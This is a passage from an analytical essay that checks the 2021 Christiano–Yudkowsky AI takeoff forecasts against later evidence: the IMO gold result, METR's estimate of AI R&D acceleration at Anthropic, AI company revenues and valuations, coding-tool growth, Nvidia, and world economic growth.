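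Broad measures of capability didn't bend with this curve, which is the best reason not to see the core of generality in it. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching break. If AI had found a mechanism that carries over to almost every domain, scores across those domains should have bent at least as sharply as the loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so scores can rise while the loss barely moves. That would explain both 2024, when capabilities sped up and the loss stayed flat, and 2026, when the loss sped up and the indexes kept rising at the same pace. Progress then looks smoother overall than in either of its parts, as one would expect if the bottleneck shifts from one kind of improvement to another.

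### The Olympiad bet

The 2021 argument produced only one clear bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano thought an AI had less than an 8% chance of winning gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky thought the chance was more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years.

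In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had won, and a commenter under the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed it when a prediction market on the question resolved. The hardest problem that year defeated both models. (Google's AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano's rules for picking the hardest problem pointed to problem 3 that year, which AlphaProof missed.)

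Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability Christiano had, so in principle the win should double the weight given to his views relative to Christiano's. One commenter thought that was far too much for a question neither man had put much effort into, and Christiano agreed that it was an unreasonable rule for other people to follow.

Christiano had also said in advance how a gold would change his own views. It would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change is surprisingly large, since it means treating a gold as about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff is coming as if it isn't. His reason was that a gold would suggest that social facts and engineering effort, rather than slow, smooth scaling, would limit takeoff. But he said the update would be somewhat smaller if AI won gold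 in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problems, which is what happened.

In the same post he explained why the bet was weak evidence about continuity. There was hardly any trend in AI mathematics to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem proving, whereas his argument for smooth progress was about crowded fields. Theorem proving also had little economic value, so the bet couldn't test his forecast of huge investment in important areas. He described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. These reasons are convincing, and he gave them before he lost, so they aren't excuses. But they fit poorly with the 20-point update, because his theory allows surprising jumps in neglected fields.

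Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold revealed little even about mathematics. A US team coach who rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems gave the five solved problems 25 or less and the unsolved one 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show whether the new models were better. Epoch thought the real achievement was reliability, because the models had one submission each and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

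Epoch's point about the contest still stands, but we no longer need the contest to tell whether AI can do hard mathematics, because models were solving open research problems within about a year. Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and harder Olympiad problems would probably have delayed the evidence against his forecast only slightly.

### AI research by AI

The two men disagreed more directly about AI research. Christiano predicted in 2021 that AI would gradually automate it before the end, and Yudkowsky said this sounded like something that would not happen.

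The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal information. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the 1.9-fold speedup was measured on Anthropic's internal capability index and that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying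 that it could help competitors.

The public part can also be read in less dramatic ways. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after the report came out, points out that OpenAI's models had a very similar twofold speedup in 2024, when they learned to reason and AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models had no such speedup then, so they may have got the same boost a year later. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits Anthropic's scores with a jump when its larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which is a smaller acceleration than METR's headline figure.

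Other evidence suggests that AI is helping researchers a lot without replacing them. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher could get done. A laboratory whose researchers work twice as fast won't necessarily progress twice as fast, because progress also depends on chips for experiments and on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

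AI now does a substantial share of AI research, human researchers still direct it, and the world hasn't ended. Christiano was right about this and Yudkowsky was wrong, whichever estimate of the speedup is most accurate.

Progress could still become very fast, since Christiano expected each doubling of research speed to come sooner than the last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If the gains compound, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That takeoff would be fast, but still continuous in the way Christiano described.

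## Did large economic effects come first, as Christiano forecast?

Several forecasts in the 2021 exchange were about money, so they are easier to check than most of what the two men said. The main one was that AI would become an enormous industry before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

### Trillions in investment and revenue

When Yudkowsky and Christiano talked in September 2021, Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He was betting on "something more like trillions" before the end, including the cost of new computer clusters. Soaring valuations of AI companies would pay for much of this, and he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too. He put Google at 1% of the US economy and expected it and its peers to grow to 10 or 20%.

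Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would rise quickly only if AI offered huge profits that regulators couldn't block, as Bitcoin had.

The valuations Christiano forecast have arrived. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, when it sold shares to the public for a record $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The company has also signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were together planning more than $600 billion of capital spending for that year, much of it for AI. Investment on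 this scale adds up to more than a trillion dollars within a few years, so this part of Christiano's forecast looks good.

High valuations alone wouldn't have troubled Yudkowsky much. He pointed out in 2021 that Tesla and Bitcoin had skyrocketed without much effect on housing or steel production.

Revenue is further behind. Companies usually report a *run rate*, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together, that is about $131 billion, or roughly 13% of the first trillion.

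Run rates exceed actual sales when a company is growing quickly, but actual sales aren't far behind. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), which covers the company's October filing. It took in another $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion that quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that quarter's pace, the two companies would take in $108 billion a year. Other companies' revenue is hard to add without double-counting, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

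Growth has been both fast and steady. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that the combined run rate tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The latest figures bring growth in 2026 to more than fourfold as well. At the same pace, the two companies would pass $1 trillion in the spring of 2028. If their revenue only doubled each year, they would pass it in late 2029. Growth may well slow, since OpenAI's run rate had been flat for two months by the end of November, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, found a warning in Anthropic's filing that growth may slow sharply.

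Christiano gave no date for the trillions in revenue, so that forecast is still open. Revenue also hasn't exceeded what Yudkowsky allowed for. He said in 2021 that if the world lasted another ten years, people might see a hundred-billion-dollar industry in "anime waifus", meaning romantic chatbots. He was wrong about the product, but he clearly thought an AI industry of that size was possible.

The relation between spending and income fits Christiano better. In a comment under the transcript he said that the crazy thing, on his view, would be for someone to spend $1 billion and then generate $100 billion a year. Anthropic is nothing like that. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, so it spent about $17.6 billion to take in $17.0 billion. (Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half looks far more dramatic, but Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of it is an accounting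 charge on convertible notes.)

### Coding tools

OpenAI had released Codex, a model that writes computer code, shortly before the 2021 conversation. Christiano thought it still wasn't useful. He expected its value to climb quickly to a starting level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. He suggested that smooth exponential growth in income from Codex should count as a win for Christiano, and "jumpier" growth as a win for Yudkowsky.

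Five doublings from $10 million in 2021 would give $320 million in 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a run rate of about $2.5 billion in February 2026 and more than $14 billion by June, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. The data firm TickerTrends estimated the run rate at $15.1 billion on 10 August. By that estimate, Claude Code was earning about 47 times what Christiano's guess implies for the original product. Growing from $10 million to $15.1 billion in five years requires revenue to more than quadruple each year.

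Revenue from coding tools also grew unevenly. Claude Code's run rate grew more than fivefold in four months and then, by TickerTrends' estimates, barely changed in July. The company behind Cursor, a rival coding tool, had only $1 million in annual recurring revenue after its founder's first 12 months of work. 鲍, in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of the company, reports that revenue later grew tenfold in less than a year and passed $1 billion by the end of 2025. This growth was far less gradual than what Christiano forecast for machine translation. In his discussion under the transcript, he expected most of its growth to come in years when its value less than tripled.

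Yudkowsky deserves credit for this. He told Christiano that if he were betting on a big jump in income, he would pick something in a lightly regulated industry "like Codex or anime waifus". He also said he might be persuaded to let Christiano bet on the smooth path while he took "literally anything else but that", and Yudkowsky would have won that bet. Christiano wanted instead to bet on whether income would be above or below some figure, because only a big jump in value would surprise him more than it surprised Yudkowsky. Christiano would probably have lost that bet too.

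But revenue has grown less smoothly for single products than for the industry. Some of Claude Code's surge came from Cursor users, as developers announced that they were cancelling their Cursor subscriptions. When Claude Code flattened, OpenAI's newer coding agent, also called Codex, was growing about four times as fast. When customers switch between rivals, each company's revenue jumps around even if the tools improve smoothly. Christiano had also expected some jumps, with their size depending on when companies chose to release products. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic looks much more like the curve he expected, though far steeper.

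Christiano's mistake about the amount also supports his larger argument. He expected weaker AI to make a great deal of money before much more powerful AI arrived, and coding tools started to do so much sooner than he predicted.

### Nvidia

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use. Christiano expected it to do well in an AI boom, but less well than other companies exposed to AI. He thought Nvidia was selling its chips at ten times their cost and that competitors such as Google would reduce this markup. He had made the same bet the year before and lost, because his shares in other semiconductor companies rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. That result made him like the bet more for the following year.

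Nvidia was worth a little over half a trillion dollars when he said this. In October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. TSMC, the chip manufacturer Christiano had compared it with, rose far less over the same period. He set no end date and did say "eventual", but the opposite happened for four years, which makes the forecast a clear miss.

Nvidia's lasting lead in chips has some bearing on takeoff, because Christiano's argument assumes that nobody can stay far ahead in a field where so much money is at stake. Yudkowsky noticed this at the time and called it "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". But he declined to make a prediction of his own, so it doesn't count as a correct forecast for him. A lasting lead in chips is also much less extreme than one laboratory jumping far ahead of all the others in AI.

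### Christiano's revenue test

In a 2023 forum discussion with Steven Byrnes, Christiano proposed using AI revenue as evidence about takeoff. He asked how much general AI systems would be earning just before growth became explosive. On the slow-takeoff view, they would be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year. On the fast-takeoff view, they could be earning almost any amount, from $10 million, if ten people in a basement built the decisive system, to $10 trillion.

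He spread the fast view's prediction evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold step gets one sixth of the probability. When revenue passes a level without explosive growth, the part of the prediction below that level has failed. On the slow view, revenue would pass every level on the way up, so none of that view's prediction has failed. If revenue is *R* dollars a year, the odds shift toward slow takeoff by a factor of 6/(13 − log₁₀*R*).

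| Yearly revenue | Share of the range used up | Factor toward slow takeoff | A 30% belief in fast takeoff becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 33% | 1.5 | 22% |
| $100 billion | 67% | 3 | 12.5% |
| $131 billion (late 2026) | 69% | 3.2 | 12% |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 | 7% |

The exact total hardly matters on this scale. If other companies doubled the 2026 figure, the 30% would drop to 10% instead of 12%.

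Until the end arrives, the test can only count against fast takeoff, which seems unfair. Christiano replied that this is how such predictions work. If Alice says the world will end at midnight and Bob says it will end at a random moment before midnight, every uneventful hour makes Bob's view less likely.

Byrnes objected that the prediction wasn't his. He thinks language models are a different kind of thing from AGI, so his belief in fast takeoff has no bearing on how much they will earn. Similarly, he argued, the law of conservation of energy can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium. It would be silly to treat the law as giving equal probability to every half-life from a femtosecond to the age of the universe, then penalize it once the true half-life is known. To forecast language models' revenue, he would look at what they can do and how big the markets are. He also thought the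 first part of the test was uninformative, because nobody sensible would have expected AI revenue to stop below $1 billion. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and people had been using bad machine translation since the 1990s.

Christiano replied that Byrnes could have no view about revenue only if he also had no view about takeoff speed. He argued that if ordinary AI transforms the world before AGI arrives, that is a slow takeoff, and AGI is no longer the thing to worry about. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect ordinary AI to stop short of transforming the world. Byrnes suggested that it might level off after becoming about as important as the internet or the car. Christiano then asked what principle would allow $1 trillion a year but rule out $10 trillion.

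Byrnes had no firm answer, though he later wrote that he mostly expected language models to assist smart people rather than replace them. He agreed that everyone surprised by language models, including himself, should change their minds to some extent, but he didn't think the revenue figure was a reason to change them further.

Christiano is right that a belief in fast takeoff implies a ceiling somewhere, but all the numbers in the table depend on his choice of range, and small changes to it matter. If the range starts at $1 billion, as Byrnes's point about translation suggests it should, today's revenue gives a factor of 2.1 and the 30% falls only to 17%. Today's revenue wouldn't change the mind of someone who had always expected the ceiling to lie between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, as Christiano acknowledged. Yudkowsky's hundred-billion-dollar chatbot industry suggests that he too would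 have put much of his probability above the present level. A factor between one and two seems fairer than three, and the range from $1 trillion to $10 trillion would be a much harder test.

### World output

World economic growth hasn't sped up. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, which is ordinary and far below the 19% a year needed for output to double in four years.

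AI revenue is still tiny compared with the world economy. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about 0.1% of that. One year of 19% growth would add about $23 trillion, more than 170 times their revenue. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021, revenue can understate AI's value to its users because competition keeps prices down. But even if the true value were ten times the revenue, it would be only about 1% of world output.

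This is what Yudkowsky forecast, but it doesn't count against Christiano. He wrote in 2023 that on both views AI has a large effect on total output only fairly close to the end, which is why he wanted a test based on AI revenue. If takeoff is coming in 2040, both men would expect 2026 to look normal.

Ordinary economic growth is a problem for Christiano's forecast only if AI is close to surpassing human experts, and some forecasters now think it is. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI development a lot. It also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

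If growth jumped to 19% in January 2027 and stayed there, the four-year doubling would finish at the end of 2030. A one-year doubling that began before then would pass the doubling test only if growth had first exceeded 19%. For example, if the one-year doubling began in January 2029, the preceding four years would include 2025 and 2026, which had ordinary growth. Output would then have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to double over the four years.

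Superhuman AI and explosive growth needn't arrive together, however. If AI beat every expert in 2027 but manufacturing limits and regulation slowed its use, output could double over the next four years and only later double in a single year. That would pass the test, even though the boom came after superhuman AI. Christiano argued that weaker systems would transform the world first.

In 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether his prediction would change if all hell broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said the prediction would have been wrong if that meant a Dyson sphere, a vast structure built around the sun to capture its energy, and not just that things felt crazy. He said some important assumptions behind the prediction would have failed, and he wouldn't trust it much at that point.

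That defense would be weaker for a takeoff in 2028. A takeoff in 2025 would have left hardly any time for the huge, competitive industry that his argument relied on, but much of that industry existed by late 2026. If overwhelmingly powerful AI arrived within two years, while world output was still growing at about 3%, it would have followed the investment he predicted but not the economic transformation.
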